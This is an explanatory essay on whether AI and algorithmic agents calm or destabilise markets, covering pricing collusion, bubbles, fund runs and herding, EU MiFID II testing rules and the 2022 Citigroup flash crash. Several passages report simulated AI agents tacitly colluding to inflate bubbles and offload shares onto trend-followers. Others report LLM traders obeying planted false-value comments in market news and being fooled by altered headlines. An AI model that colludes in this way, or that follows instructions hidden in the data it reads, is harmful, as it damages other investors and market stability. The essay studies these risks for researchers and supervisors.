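Agents that learn to compete less do not always charge more. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) simulated two Q-learning sellers that chose a price and a bid for the top advertising position on a results page. When many shoppers looked at only the first few products, the sellers settled on prices below the competitive level.

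The sellers learned to bid less for advertising, which lowered the cost of each sale. Suppose a product costs $10 to make, and competition for the top position adds $4 in advertising per sale. At a price of $16, the seller keeps $2. If both sellers bid less and advertising costs only $1 per sale, they can charge $14.50 and keep $3.50. They also sell more, because the lower price attracts shoppers who would otherwise buy elsewhere.

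The platform loses advertising revenue but earns more in commission on the extra sales. Zhao and Berman found that the platform would increase its profit by raising the commission but not by raising the minimum bid, because sellers would respond to a higher minimum by bidding even less often or less aggressively.

To check the prediction, the researchers collected data on more than 2,000 search terms and 2 million products on Amazon. Prices were lower where algorithmic pricing was more common and shoppers searched less. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, reports that algorithms raised prices where shoppers compared more products. Berman gives toothpaste as an example of a product for which advertising matters more, and electronics as an example of one that people compare more.

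The evidence from Amazon is less direct than the simulation. Zhao and Berman inferred algorithm use from how sellers' prices moved together, and estimated how much shoppers searched from product rankings and sales. Products in the two kinds of market may also differ in other ways that affect prices. Even so, the study is an exception to the claim that better pricing software means higher prices. It does not show that sellers compete harder, because they still hold back on their bids, which are a cost to them.

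Better forecasts can also lower prices. Zhao and Berman cite a 2019 model by Miklós-Thal and Tucker in which a seller that can predict when demand will be high has more to gain from undercutting its rivals at those times. Sellers that had kept prices high together may then have to settle for lower ones.

### Strong agents among weak ones

Most tests of capable agents pair them with copies of themselves, but real markets mix simple repricers, human sellers and more advanced programs. Hillenbrand and colleagues therefore ran 75 more pairs, covering every combination of their five LLM set-ups. The average price was only 3.55, not significantly different from the 3.43 for people using the basic dashboard.

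In 15 of those pairs, both models used reasoning, and their average price was 5.20. The other 60 pairs must therefore have averaged about 3.14. One seller without reasoning often seemed to be enough to keep prices low, though in some of these 60 pairs neither model used reasoning. Fifteen pairs is also a small sample.

One undercutter can bring the price down. Suppose a tit-for-tat rule meets a rule that always charges one point less than its rival, and both start at 10. If the undercutter moves first, it goes to 9, tit-for-tat matches it, the undercutter goes to 8, and so on until the price reaches 2 in period 16 and stays there. The price averages 3.28 over the 50 periods. The undercutter earns about 2.1 points per period and the tit-for-tat seller 1.2, whereas each would have earned 5 if the undercutter had matched its rival's price instead.

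The human data show a similar effect. Hillenbrand and colleagues matched the rules that participants had built for their first game with every first-game rule from the basic dashboard. Rules from the tit-for-tat group raised the average price by 0.63 points, compared with 1.85 points when both sellers had seen the button. So about a third of the effect remained when only one seller had received the advice.

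Whether a more capable seller can raise prices against a naive rival depends on how the rival sets its own price. In Brown and MacKay's results, the naive rival changes its price in response to its own profits, so a faster firm can raise prices by making high prices look attractive to the rival. A fixed undercutting rule ignores profits and keeps cutting until it reaches its minimum price, whatever the stronger seller does.

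The owner of the undercutting rule may still change it after seeing the results. Participants in the dashboard experiment had four chances to change theirs, but average prices showed no clear trend from the first game to the fifth. An owner who reviews a repricer's settings once a year would learn even more slowly. As long as such rules remain common, giving some sellers better agents may do little to raise prices, and the price war will usually end at one seller's minimum price.

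## Whether more capable trading agents calm or feed crashes

A seller that foresees a price war can avoid it by holding its price, but a trader that foresees a crash gains by selling before everyone else does, which may bring the crash forward. The debate among economists over whether skilled traders steady prices is much older than computerized trading.

### Two theories of skilled speculation

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators who make money steady prices, because they have to buy when the price is low, which raises it, and sell when it is high, which lowers it. Speculators who do the reverse lose money and eventually drop out. If Friedman was right, more capable trading agents would act like bargain hunters, who lower the loop gain, g, by buying as prices fall.

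Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann described an exception in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (1990). Their model has three kinds of trader. Trend-followers buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Passive investors buy when the price is below the asset's value and sell when it is above. Rational speculators learn the news one period before everyone else.

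Suppose a share is worth $100, and good news raises its value to $110. For every $1 the price rose in period 1, trend-followers buy 5 shares in period 2. All other investors together sell 10 shares in period 2 for every $1 the price is above the share's value.

| Period | What happens | Price without speculators | Price with speculators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only speculators know the news | $100 | $120 |
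| 2 | Everyone learns the news, and trend-followers react to the last price change | $110 | $120 |
| 3 | The share pays out its value | $110 | $110 |

If speculators pushed the price only to $110 in period 1, trend-followers would buy 50 shares in period 2, and the others would sell that many only at $115. Any speculator who works this out will buy in period 1 at a price below $115. Their buying raises the period 1 price, so trend-followers will buy even more in period 2. The process stops at $120, where trend-followers buy 100 shares and the others will sell 100.

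The loop gain is 5/10, or 0.5, so news worth $10 moves the price by $20. If trend-followers bought 10 or more shares per dollar of price increase, the price would never settle.

Competition removes the profit on the speculators' early purchases, since the price is $120 in both periods. They profit in period 2 by selling borrowed shares for $10 more than they are worth. The trend-followers lose $1,000 in total. The speculators are therefore both profitable and destabilising, which Friedman's argument rules out.

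Trend-followers who keep losing money may still last, although Friedman could have argued otherwise. Some, such as leveraged funds, follow trends because their rules require it, and their investors may keep adding money. On 5 February 2018, traders bid up VIX futures shortly before the volatility funds had to buy them, much as the speculators do in the model.

Skilled traders can also calm the same market if they arrive later. Suppose a false rumour lifts the price from its true value of $100 to $110, and trend-followers then buy 50 shares. If other investors sell 5 shares for every $1 the price is above $100, it stays at $110. If speculators who know the rumour is false sell another 5 shares per dollar, the price falls to $105. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2012) treats the 1990 model as a special case of a broader one, which also contains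 an example of stabilising speculation. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether better traders stabilise or destabilise prices.

### Programs that learn to build a bubble

*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two experiments by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji. They simulated a financial market in which reinforcement-learning agents replaced informed speculators.

Speculators who have the same information earn more if they all trade on it cautiously, because aggressive trading quickly moves the price and uses up the profit. In one experiment, agents using ordinary Q-learning, which only reacts to past results, learned to hold back without communicating, but only when there was either little or a lot of random trading in the market.

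When there was little random trading, the agents learned to all trade aggressively if the price passed a certain threshold, so none gained by trading aggressively on its own. When there was a lot of random trading, some aggressive trades lost money through bad luck, and the agents stopped trying them. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both made the market less liquid, which would strengthen any selling loop in the same market because each sale would move the price further.

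The other experiment, reported in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), gave the agents a planning module that predicts how a trade now will affect later market conditions. The market also contained trend-followers and arbitrageurs with limited resources. When trend-following was strong, the planning agents learned to buy together after good news, push the price above the asset's value, and then sell to the trend-followers. They could also do the reverse and push the price below the asset's value.

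Unlike De Long's speculators, who are numerous and compete with one another, these agents are few and coordinate both the rise and the sale. Dou points out two obstacles to this coordination. First, once the bubble is large, each agent gains by selling before the others. If the price is $120 and each agent's sale lowers it by $5, the first to sell gets more than the second, so both have an incentive to sell early and the bubble may never form. Second, if no large bubble forms, the agents have little means of punishing one that cheats. The simulated agents overcame both obstacles with a more elaborate version of the price-threshold rule.

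These experiments support De Long's side of the argument, since agents that plan ahead destabilised the market in a way that purely reactive agents did not. But the result depends on strong trend-following, and Goldstein illustrates it with a single price path instead of reporting an average effect.

He also argues that the findings should carry over to real markets, because AI agents cannot tell an experiment from the real thing. But even if the agents behave the same way in both places, the other traders might not. Real trend-followers may change their rules after a loss, and rival firms will train different agents. Some pricing agents that had learnt to keep prices high together stopped when researchers moved them to a new market.

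### A run on a fund

Withdrawals from a fund, like trades, can create a feedback loop. Suppose ten investors each have $100 in a fund whose assets will grow by 10%. Anyone may withdraw $100 early, but because the assets are hard to sell quickly, the fund must sell $125 worth to raise the cash. An investor who stays gets $110 if nobody withdraws, about $103 if two others withdraw, and about $98 if three do. Staying therefore makes sense only if an investor expects at most two others to leave, so if everyone expects a run, everyone has a reason to withdraw.

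In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated a game of this kind with AI investors. Both Q-learning agents and LLM agents withdrew when the fund's prospects were clearly bad and stayed when they were clearly good. In between, where either outcome could be self-fulfilling, Q-learning agents settled on a sharp cutoff and all did the same thing. LLM agents with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some withdrew and some stayed.

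The two kinds of agent also differed when the fund's investment could fail completely. In theory, this possibility should not matter to investors who care only about the average return. The LLM agents calculated that average and behaved much as before, but the Q-learning agents withdrew far too often, even from sound funds.

Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a bad experience stops an agent from trying an option again. Suppose staying pays $120 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, an average of $108. After one failure, an agent with a learning rate of 0.15 lowers its estimate of staying from $108 to $91.80, so it prefers to withdraw for $100. Because it no longer stays, it does not see the good results that would correct its estimate. The same kind of learning error made Goldstein's agents avoid aggressive trades, but here it causes a run.

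LLM agents became easier to predict when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's prospects. Their beliefs about each other converged, and they withdrew at close to the theoretical cutoff. Q-learning agents given the same kind of estimates ended up in partial runs that never stopped.

In this simulation, agents that reason were less likely to start a needless run than agents that learn by trial and error. However, the game has no market price that falls as the agents sell, so it is better evidence of how a run starts than of how a crash spreads.

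### When capable models respond alike

Agents that respond to a falling price in the same way raise the loop gain, g. Suppose 100 programs each trade 800 shares after a $1 fall, and selling 100,000 shares lowers the price by $1. If 60 programs sell and 40 buy, they sell a net 16,000 shares and g is 0.16. If all 100 sell, g is 0.8. A $1 shock leads to a total fall of $1.19 in the first case and $5 in the second.

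In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether more capable LLMs trade more alike. They gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios that varied a share's price relative to its value, its recent price trend, its volatility and analysts' opinions. Buying below value and selling above it steadies the price, so they removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and value. They then compared what remained for all 21 pairs of models.

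Pairs of models with higher average scores on general ability tests behaved more alike. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so using models from several companies may add less variety than one might expect.

Similarity limits how far the models' individual quirks cancel out. If N models each have a variance of σ² in the remaining part of their trades, and ρ is the average correlation between them, the variance of their average trade is:

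(1 − ρ) × σ²/N + ρ × σ²

Only the first term shrinks as more models join. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. With 100 independent models, the variance would be about 0.0002, but with this much correlation it cannot fall below 0.010.

The link with ability is less certain than it appears from the statistics. Each of the seven models appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can influence much of the result. The models range from a small Llama 3.2 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaving out the largest models. Part of the pattern may arise because weak models answer erratically. The measure also combines reactions to price trends, which affect the loop gain, with reactions to analysts' opinions, which affect the size of the initial shock.

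Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset, in which LLM agents traded alongside random traders for 100 rounds. The asset's value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. As LLM agents replaced random traders, the price followed the value more closely on average, as Friedman would have predicted. But Ross and colleagues call the result mixed, because LLM agents also made the market less stable at its worst moments.

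Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, traded the most cautiously and left an average pricing error of about $2.10, compared with $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which traded the most aggressively. Aggressive correction worked well in this market but could overshoot in a less liquid one.

False information reversed the benefit. In every round, all agents received eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling them to use a lower figure. When only LLM agents traded, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

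This failure is severe but not necessarily a feedback loop, because if every agent believes the same false value, the price can settle near it and stay there. The comments also told the agents what to do, so the experiment partly measures how readily they follow instructions hidden in market news.

Less obvious manipulation can work too. The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* describes a study in which Advije Rizvani, Giovanni Apruzzese and Pavel Laskov tested ten LLM-based trading models. All ten made money over 14 months, but small changes to news headlines, such as swapping letters for nearly identical ones, fooled them all. In the worst case, false news about one share on one day lowered a model's total return by about 18 percentage points.

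### Bubbles among language models

LLM agents may also speculate instead of trading towards an asset's value. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility in asset markets. De Long's model suggests that capable agents will make prices more volatile when they trade among trend-followers, because they can then earn more by joining the trend early than by opposing it.

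*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) looks for the causes of bubbles in AI agents' written reasoning. It scores twenty features of that reasoning, including a tendency to follow past prices, and examines how they differ during bubbles. It also tests whether the agents' stated plans predict their trades and how changing their prompts alters the market. Prompts had a large effect on LLM sellers, so the same model could plausibly calm or inflate a market depending on its prompt.

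The finance researcher Alejandro Lopez-Lira found that LLMs could trade effectively, but *Academic warns of systemic risk from AI-powered trading* quotes him as saying that their strategies showed "very strange, correlated trading behaviour". Their skill as individual traders therefore does not rule out a problem for the market as a whole.

### Why varying the risk checks helps more than varying the models

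An automated adviser makes its clients trade in two ways. It forms views about which shares to buy, and it runs risk checks that cut a client's holdings when markets become dangerous. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market in which AI advisers do both for many clients, to see which makes crashes worse.

Kohli's theory uses the same amplification factor as other selling loops, 1/(1 − g). For a rule that sells in proportion to losses, the loop gain is:

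g = share of clients using the rule × sales per 1% fall × clients' share of the market × price impact

If the rule holds m dollars of shares for every dollar a client can afford to lose, and shares make up a fraction e of the portfolio, it sells (m − 1) × e percent of the portfolio for each 1% fall in share prices. With m = 3 and e = 0.6, that is 1.2%. Suppose the clients' portfolios are worth 10% of the market and half of them use the rule. They then sell 0.06% of the market for each 1% fall. If selling 0.1% of the market lowers prices by 0.5%, those sales lower prices by a further 0.3%. The loop gain is therefore 0.3, and repeated rounds of selling make the total fall 43% larger than the initial shock.

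The full simulation covers 20 US shares and draws on daily returns from 1990 to 2022. Half of the clients have a rule that cuts their holdings when volatility rises, and 30% have one that halves their holdings after a 15% loss. Kohli measured how far the clients' own trades pushed the market down over the worst 1% of five-day periods. This drop was at least 0.62% when the clients held 1% of the market, 1.41% when they held 5%, and 2.16% when they held 15%.

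The table shows how changes to the system affected that loss when clients held 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Ten AI providers of equal size instead of one dominant provider | No detectable change |
| Large random differences added to each adviser's views | 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A limit on the clients' combined trading once it becomes heavy | 35% smaller |
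| Different risk-check settings for different clients | 52% smaller |
| The last three changes together | 63% smaller |

Advisers' views mostly lead clients to move money from one share to another. If every adviser prefers Apple to Tesla, clients buy Apple and sell Tesla, and the market as a whole barely moves. A risk check, however, reduces all of a client's shareholdings at once. When thousands of clients have the same settings, the same rise in volatility triggers their sales on the same day. Different settings spread those sales out.

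The feedback loop itself was weak. Kohli assumes that selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far, so a cascade loses force as it grows. Even with price impact proportional to the amount sold, risk checks for every client and a 20% share of the market, the estimated loop gain was only 0.06. Most of the loss therefore came from clients selling together in response to outside events, and little from sales that triggered more sales.

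Having several providers helps if only one of them fails. When Kohli gave false information to a provider that served 80% of clients, prices fell by up to 1.05%. The same error at one of ten equal providers lowered prices by 0.19%. When all providers received the false information, the number of providers made little difference.

Kohli also replayed past crises with AI-advised clients holding 10% of the market. In the fast crash of 2020, they added about 8.6 percentage points to the fall, which was 39.7% without them. In the slower crisis of 2008, clients following the same rules made the lowest point about 1.5 points higher, because they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

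These numbers depend on the model's assumptions. Kohli's advisers follow fixed rules and are not LLMs, and nobody yet has data on real trading of this kind. The model also has no traders who foresee the sales. Kohli acknowledges that such traders might either absorb the sales or sell ahead of them, and Friedman and De Long disagree about which they would do.

### How much of this has reached real markets

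Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen of New York University studied nearly a million fund holdings and found that portfolios had become more similar as AI spread, according to The Straits Times. The increase was larger at firms that used AI more. Funds that own the same shares are likely to sell the same shares in a crisis, which would raise the loop gain. But the study measured holdings, not reactions to falling prices, and firms that adopt AI may have become more alike for other reasons.

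Many investors use AI, but few let it trade alone. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions. The Straits Times reports that 58% of fund managers in a 2025 industry survey expected to use AI more in their investment process, up from 20% two years earlier. But Christine Lagarde, the president of the ECB, has said that 5% of surveyed asset managers give AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority.

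Feedback loops run more slowly when people approve each trade, but those people may still follow the same advice as everyone else. Investors can therefore end up with similar portfolios well before autonomous trading becomes widespread.

Some practitioners consider the danger remote. Klement, in *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, writes that he had to use a simulation because AI-driven investing does not yet make up a major share of market activity. He also expects many small local models rather than one dominant LLM. That might make traders less alike, although small models could still learn from the same data.

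Central banks take the risk more seriously, but mostly as something to prepare for. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that the next surprise in AI should not become a test of financial stability. She cited the speed of progress, with the length of software task that the latest models could complete doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. These figures suggest that capable trading agents could arrive quickly, but they don't show whether such agents would calm a market or destabilise it. The Bank of England, the BIS and Germany's Bundesbank also have a joint project on herding, the tendency of traders to move in the same direction.

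Ross and colleagues cite a December 2025 report by Stephen Cecchetti and others for the concern that institutions with similar models may behave more alike and become harder to supervise. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, published the report. Hansen and Lee (2026), two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, likewise noted at a June 2026 conference that earlier research had stressed the risk of more correlated trading.

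Supervisors cannot yet check these concerns directly because, as Goldstein points out, no available data show which traders use which algorithms. Kohli proposes that firms combine their clients' trades in encrypted form, so that a supervisor sees only the total. Comparing that total with market prices would show the two quantities needed to estimate the loop gain: how much AI-advised clients sell after a price fall, and how far their sales move the price.

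## What European rules require firms and trading venues to test

MiFID II (Directive 2014/65/EU), the EU's main law on trading in financial instruments such as shares, bonds and futures, requires firms to test each trading algorithm before they use it and exchanges to provide somewhere to test it. The law relies on these tests instead of measurements of how strongly the programs in a market react to each other, which supervisors cannot yet make.

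Article 17 of the directive covers firms that trade with algorithms, and Article 48 covers trading venues, which include exchanges and other organised markets. The European Commission set out the details in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* for firms and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* for venues.

### Who has to test, and against what

Under MiFID II, trading is algorithmic if a computer automatically decides at least one detail of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, reads this definition broadly. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) counts trading as algorithmic even if a trader approves every order before it goes out, as long as a program chose the size. ESMA's examples include rebalancing a portfolio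 by preset rules and selling at a stop-loss level, so the definition covers several of the rules that make traders sell as prices fall. It does not cover programs that only choose the venue for an order, or that only point out an opportunity to a trader who then acts without an algorithm.

The duties apply to investment firms, banks that provide investment services, and some other members of trading venues. A firm remains fully responsible when it buys its algorithm from a supplier. If it gives clients direct electronic access to an exchange, it must also ensure that they comply. Online repricers face no comparable duty under MiFID II because books and petrol are not financial instruments.

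Article 17(1), quoted in *Surveilling for disorderly trading* (2018), requires controls that stop a firm's systems from working "in a way that may create or contribute to a disorderly market". Under the regulation for firms, a firm's test methods must ensure that an algorithm "does not contribute to disorderly trading conditions" and keeps working effectively when the market is under stress.

The word "contribute" matters for feedback loops because it can apply to an algorithm that would be harmless on its own. But the regulation for venues uses "disorderly trading conditions" without defining it, which leaves firms a lot of room to decide what to test.

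### One selling program, from first test to annual review

Suppose a bank writes a program that sells a client's futures at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, the rule the largest seller followed in the crash of 6 May 2010. The table lists the steps the bank must complete.

| Step | What the bank checks | Who signs | What evidence remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development tests | The program works as intended, follows the rules, does not contribute to disorderly conditions, and can be switched off | A person whom senior management has designated | Documented test methods, and a record of who made and approved each material change |
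| Conformance test | The program communicates correctly with the venue's systems | No named signatory | A report of the results, which the venue gives only to the bank |
| Certification | The bank has tested the program against disorderly conditions | The bank, as a member of the venue | A declaration that explains how it tested |
| Controlled release | The program stays within preset limits | No named signatory | The limits |
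| Annual review | Algorithms, controls and staff procedures still meet the rules, and systems can handle stress | Risk managers write the report, internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it | A validation report |

The bank must run the development tests in an environment separate from live trading. It can build that environment itself or get it from a venue or supplier, and it chooses its own test methods. Its testers would probably confirm that the program sells 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 were traded.

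The conformance test checks how the program communicates with the exchange, including whether it can place, change and cancel orders and cope with a lost data feed or the restart of trading after a halt. The 9% program could pass every part of this test, since its problem is not in how it handles the exchange's messages.

Certification provides limited assurance. The exchange must offer its members a place to test against disorderly conditions, but they don't have to use it. The exchange also doesn't have to check the bank's test results or whether its methods were adequate. National supervisors can examine the bank's records, but the regulation doesn't require anyone outside the bank to review them before release.

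Before release, the bank limits the number of instruments the program trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions, and the number of venues it uses. Setting these limits is probably the most useful step against the loop in which the program's own sales raise the volume it follows, because a tight enough limit on its orders would slow the sale even if nobody had foreseen the loop.

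Some firms also begin with small pilot trades. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found this when it examined ten trading firms, and its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) lists it as good practice. Pilot trades can reveal a programming error with little money at risk, but in this example a pilot order of 500 contracts would end within a minute, before resales of those contracts could raise the volume that the program follows.

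The annual stress tests use twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume that the firm handled in the previous six months. They check whether the firm's computers can keep up, but not how that much trading would affect the price. ESMA acknowledges that the volume test is hard to run, because it covers everything from creating an order to processing the completed trade, and asks only for "a reasonable level of assurance".

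Exchanges have similar duties. Their systems must handle twice the highest number of messages per second recorded in the previous five years, and exchanges must simulate message surges and failures of their own functions. These tests also concern capacity. Exchanges must also have automatic mechanisms to halt or constrain trading, keep them running during all trading hours, and test them before introducing them and periodically afterwards. They must block orders whose price, value or size is outside set limits. A halt can interrupt a loop that nobody predicted, as the five-second pause in the E-mini did in 2010.

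### Why recorded data cannot reveal a loop

In a feedback loop, an algorithm reacts to the market and the market reacts in turn. The European Commission's explanation of the test against disorderly conditions mentions only how an algorithm reacts to conditions that may create a disorderly market.

Many firms test with recordings of past trading. Of the ten firms in the FCA's review, some used historical periods of stress, some theoretical scenarios, and others both. The FCA praised firms that chose turbulent periods and promptly added new ones, and criticised some for testing too few kinds of scenario. The main problem with recordings, even of turbulent days, is that the recorded traders do the same thing whatever the program does.

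A test on recorded data can understate how fast the 9% program would sell in a live market. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in each minute of the recording, the program sells 900 a minute throughout the test. Adding the program's own sales to the recorded volume raises the figure to 989. But with six resales of each contract, as in the earlier example of the volume loop, the program's live sales would reach 1,957 a minute. Both tests would show the program selling steadily at about half that rate.

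Testing against recorded prices has the same weakness. If the price rebounded at 2:46 on the original day, it rebounds at 2:46 in every test, even if the program's sales would have used up the buy orders that made the rebound possible.

Testers can correct part of this by adding an estimate of price impact. Such a test might show that a program's own sales produce a loop gain of 0.4, well below 1. If another firm's program follows the same rule, that firm could run the same test and also get 0.4, but the true gain with both programs trading is 0.8, and a $1 shock becomes a fall of $5 instead of $1.67.

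### Tests in which the market reacts

A venue can meet its duty to provide a test facility in either of two ways. It can offer a simulation that reproduces live trading as realistically as possible, including disorderly conditions, or it can offer testing symbols, which are dummy instruments that members trade only for test purposes.

Testing on a dummy instrument is better than testing against a recording because the order book changes when the program trades. But other firms' programs react only if those firms are testing at the same time, and they may behave differently when no money is at stake. This kind of facility is good for finding errors in how a program handles orders, but it will usually miss a feedback loop between firms. A full simulation can reveal more if it includes traders who react to the program's orders.

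ABIDES, an open-source simulator that David Byrd, Maria Hybinette and Tucker Hybinette Balch introduced in 2019, simulates how other traders react to the program being tested. One program acts as the exchange and keeps an order book. Many other programs, each with its own trading rule, send it orders and receive its messages after a short delay. A tester can run the same simulated day with and without the program under test and compare the prices. The difference includes the other simulated traders' reactions, so the test covers the whole feedback loop.

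It is hard to know whether the simulated traders react as real ones would. Suppose the bank tests its 9% program in three simulators that differ only in how often intermediaries resell each contract.

| Times each contract changes hands | Loop gain | Volume a minute | Program's sales a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | levels off at about 13,700 | 1,233 |
| 6 | 0.54 | levels off at about 21,740 | 1,957 |
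| 12 | 1.08 | keeps growing | keep growing until the order is complete |

Without the program, all three simulators could produce the same trading volume of 10,000 contracts a minute and very similar prices. Researchers often validate a simulator by checking whether its prices share statistical features with real ones, such as the tendency of large moves to follow other large moves. All three might pass that check, even though their results differ on whether the program is safe. To choose among them, the bank would need data on how intermediaries respond to a very large seller, and days with such a seller are rare.

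A simulator is therefore more useful for finding dangerous conditions than for showing that a program is safe. In this example, the bank can use it to find how much reselling would make the loop run away, then cap the program's sales or make it slow down when volume suddenly rises.

Neither regulation requires a market-wide exercise, in which several firms would connect their actual programs to the same test market and run them through the same shock. Of these methods, only this one could measure how real programs react to each other, and even one exercise might help the bank choose between its three simulators.

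Such an exercise would also be hard to organise. Firms would worry about revealing their strategies, and some might use more cautious settings than they do in live trading. An exercise on a single exchange would leave out the links between markets that mattered in 2010. The results could become outdated as soon as one firm changed its program.

### The European flash crash of 2 May 2022

The best-documented European case since MiFID II took effect began with a typing error. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company wanted to sell $58 million of shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units, and the order system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

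At 8:56 a.m., the system showed 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader overrode them all. Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, stopped $248 billion of the basket. After the trader confirmed the rest, further controls stopped another $7 billion, and the remaining $189 billion reached an algorithm that was meant to sell the shares in small pieces over the rest of the day.

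While the algorithm was selling, other controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. The trader noticed the mistake and, at 9:10, cancelled what was left. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries, 24 times as much as the trader had intended to sell. Citigroup lost $48 million.

An index of shares in continental Europe fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, then largely recovered. Because the fall is measured from the previous day's close, it may include some losses from before the error. The FCA writes only that the sales "coincided" with the fall, which leaves open how much of it came from other traders' programs reacting. The episode began with an order that should never have reached Citigroup's algorithm, not with a failure in how algorithms interacted.

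### Which of Citigroup's failures were failures of testing

In May 2024, the FCA fined the London company £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, fined it another £33.9 million. The company settled early, which reduced both fines by 30%.

Most of the failures concerned order controls. The company had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), such a block would have stopped the whole basket. The limit for each share in a basket was $2 billion, and the company later cut it to $250 million. It also had no hard block that compared an order with the share's usual daily trading volume.

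Monitoring failed as well. The team that normally watched these orders was on planned leave, and its replacements did not act on 284 alerts. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The PRA also faulted the company for testing its systems one at a time and never testing how an order flowed through all of them to an exchange. Such a test could have revealed gaps between the controls. The breaches the FCA lists concern controls and monitoring, not testing.

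An incident in May 2018 shows why the flow between systems matters. A client wanted to transfer about 3.5 million shares of one company between two banks, so Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange's size limit worked as intended and blocked both orders. Citigroup staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent 2 million shares of it to the closing auction without the matching sale. That was about 85% of a normal day's trading, and it pushed the price up. When the price fell back the next morning, Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

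Even the test that the PRA wanted would have covered only Citigroup's own systems and their connection to an exchange. It would have helped stop an erroneous order but would not have shown how other firms' programs would react to the sales. The penalties therefore give firms a strong reason to improve order controls, but a much weaker one to test for feedback loops with other firms.

### Guidance since the crash

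In 2024, ESMA and national supervisors reviewed how firms across the EU check orders before sending them, in response to what ESMA calls the 2022 flash crash in the Nordics. Most firms had these checks, but their practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA published a supervisory briefing in February 2026 to make supervision more consistent.

Several parts of the briefing address weaknesses like Citigroup's. A limit that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as a hard block. ESMA recommends requiring traders to take an active step to override a soft block, such as retyping the order details. Firms should also apply their limits to the whole order as well as to the pieces an algorithm splits it into, because each piece can look normal even when the total is far too large.

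Under ESMA's guidance, a firm has to repeat its tests after a material change, meaning one that may alter an algorithm's behaviour or risks. Examples include new decision rules, new markets and retraining a machine-learning component. Firms should also watch for small adjustments that add up to a large untested change. This matters particularly for an agent that learns while it trades, since its reaction rule may have changed a good deal since the last test even if no single update looked important.

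ESMA also considers it good practice for firms, where feasible, to measure the price impact of their orders during the day and adjust their limits accordingly. This practice comes closest to managing a loop gain. A firm that sees its sales moving the price twice as far as usual could halve its limits without knowing other firms' rules. This would weaken its own part of the loop just as liquidity disappears.

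The EU's AI Act currently adds little to these testing requirements. An algorithm that meets the act's definition of an AI system has to comply with it, but according to ESMA, trading is not among the uses the act treats as high-risk. That list is subject to annual review.

The FCA's review, published in August 2025, covered the UK's version of the rules for firms. All ten firms reviewed had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, but their simulation tests varied more. Some tests lacked sophistication, and firms that used suppliers' algorithms relied on the suppliers' tests. The FCA wants testing to keep pace with the speed and complexity of markets, and to cover several types of asset where relevant. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) shows that the regulator obtained formal assurances about compliance, called attestations, from two firms.

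ESMA's briefing is not binding, and the FCA's review created no new requirements. ESMA (2026) may update the briefing as markets and technology develop. The EU regulation for venues was still in force in September 2026, so exchanges still had to accept a member's declaration and had no duty to check whether the member's test included a market that reacts.
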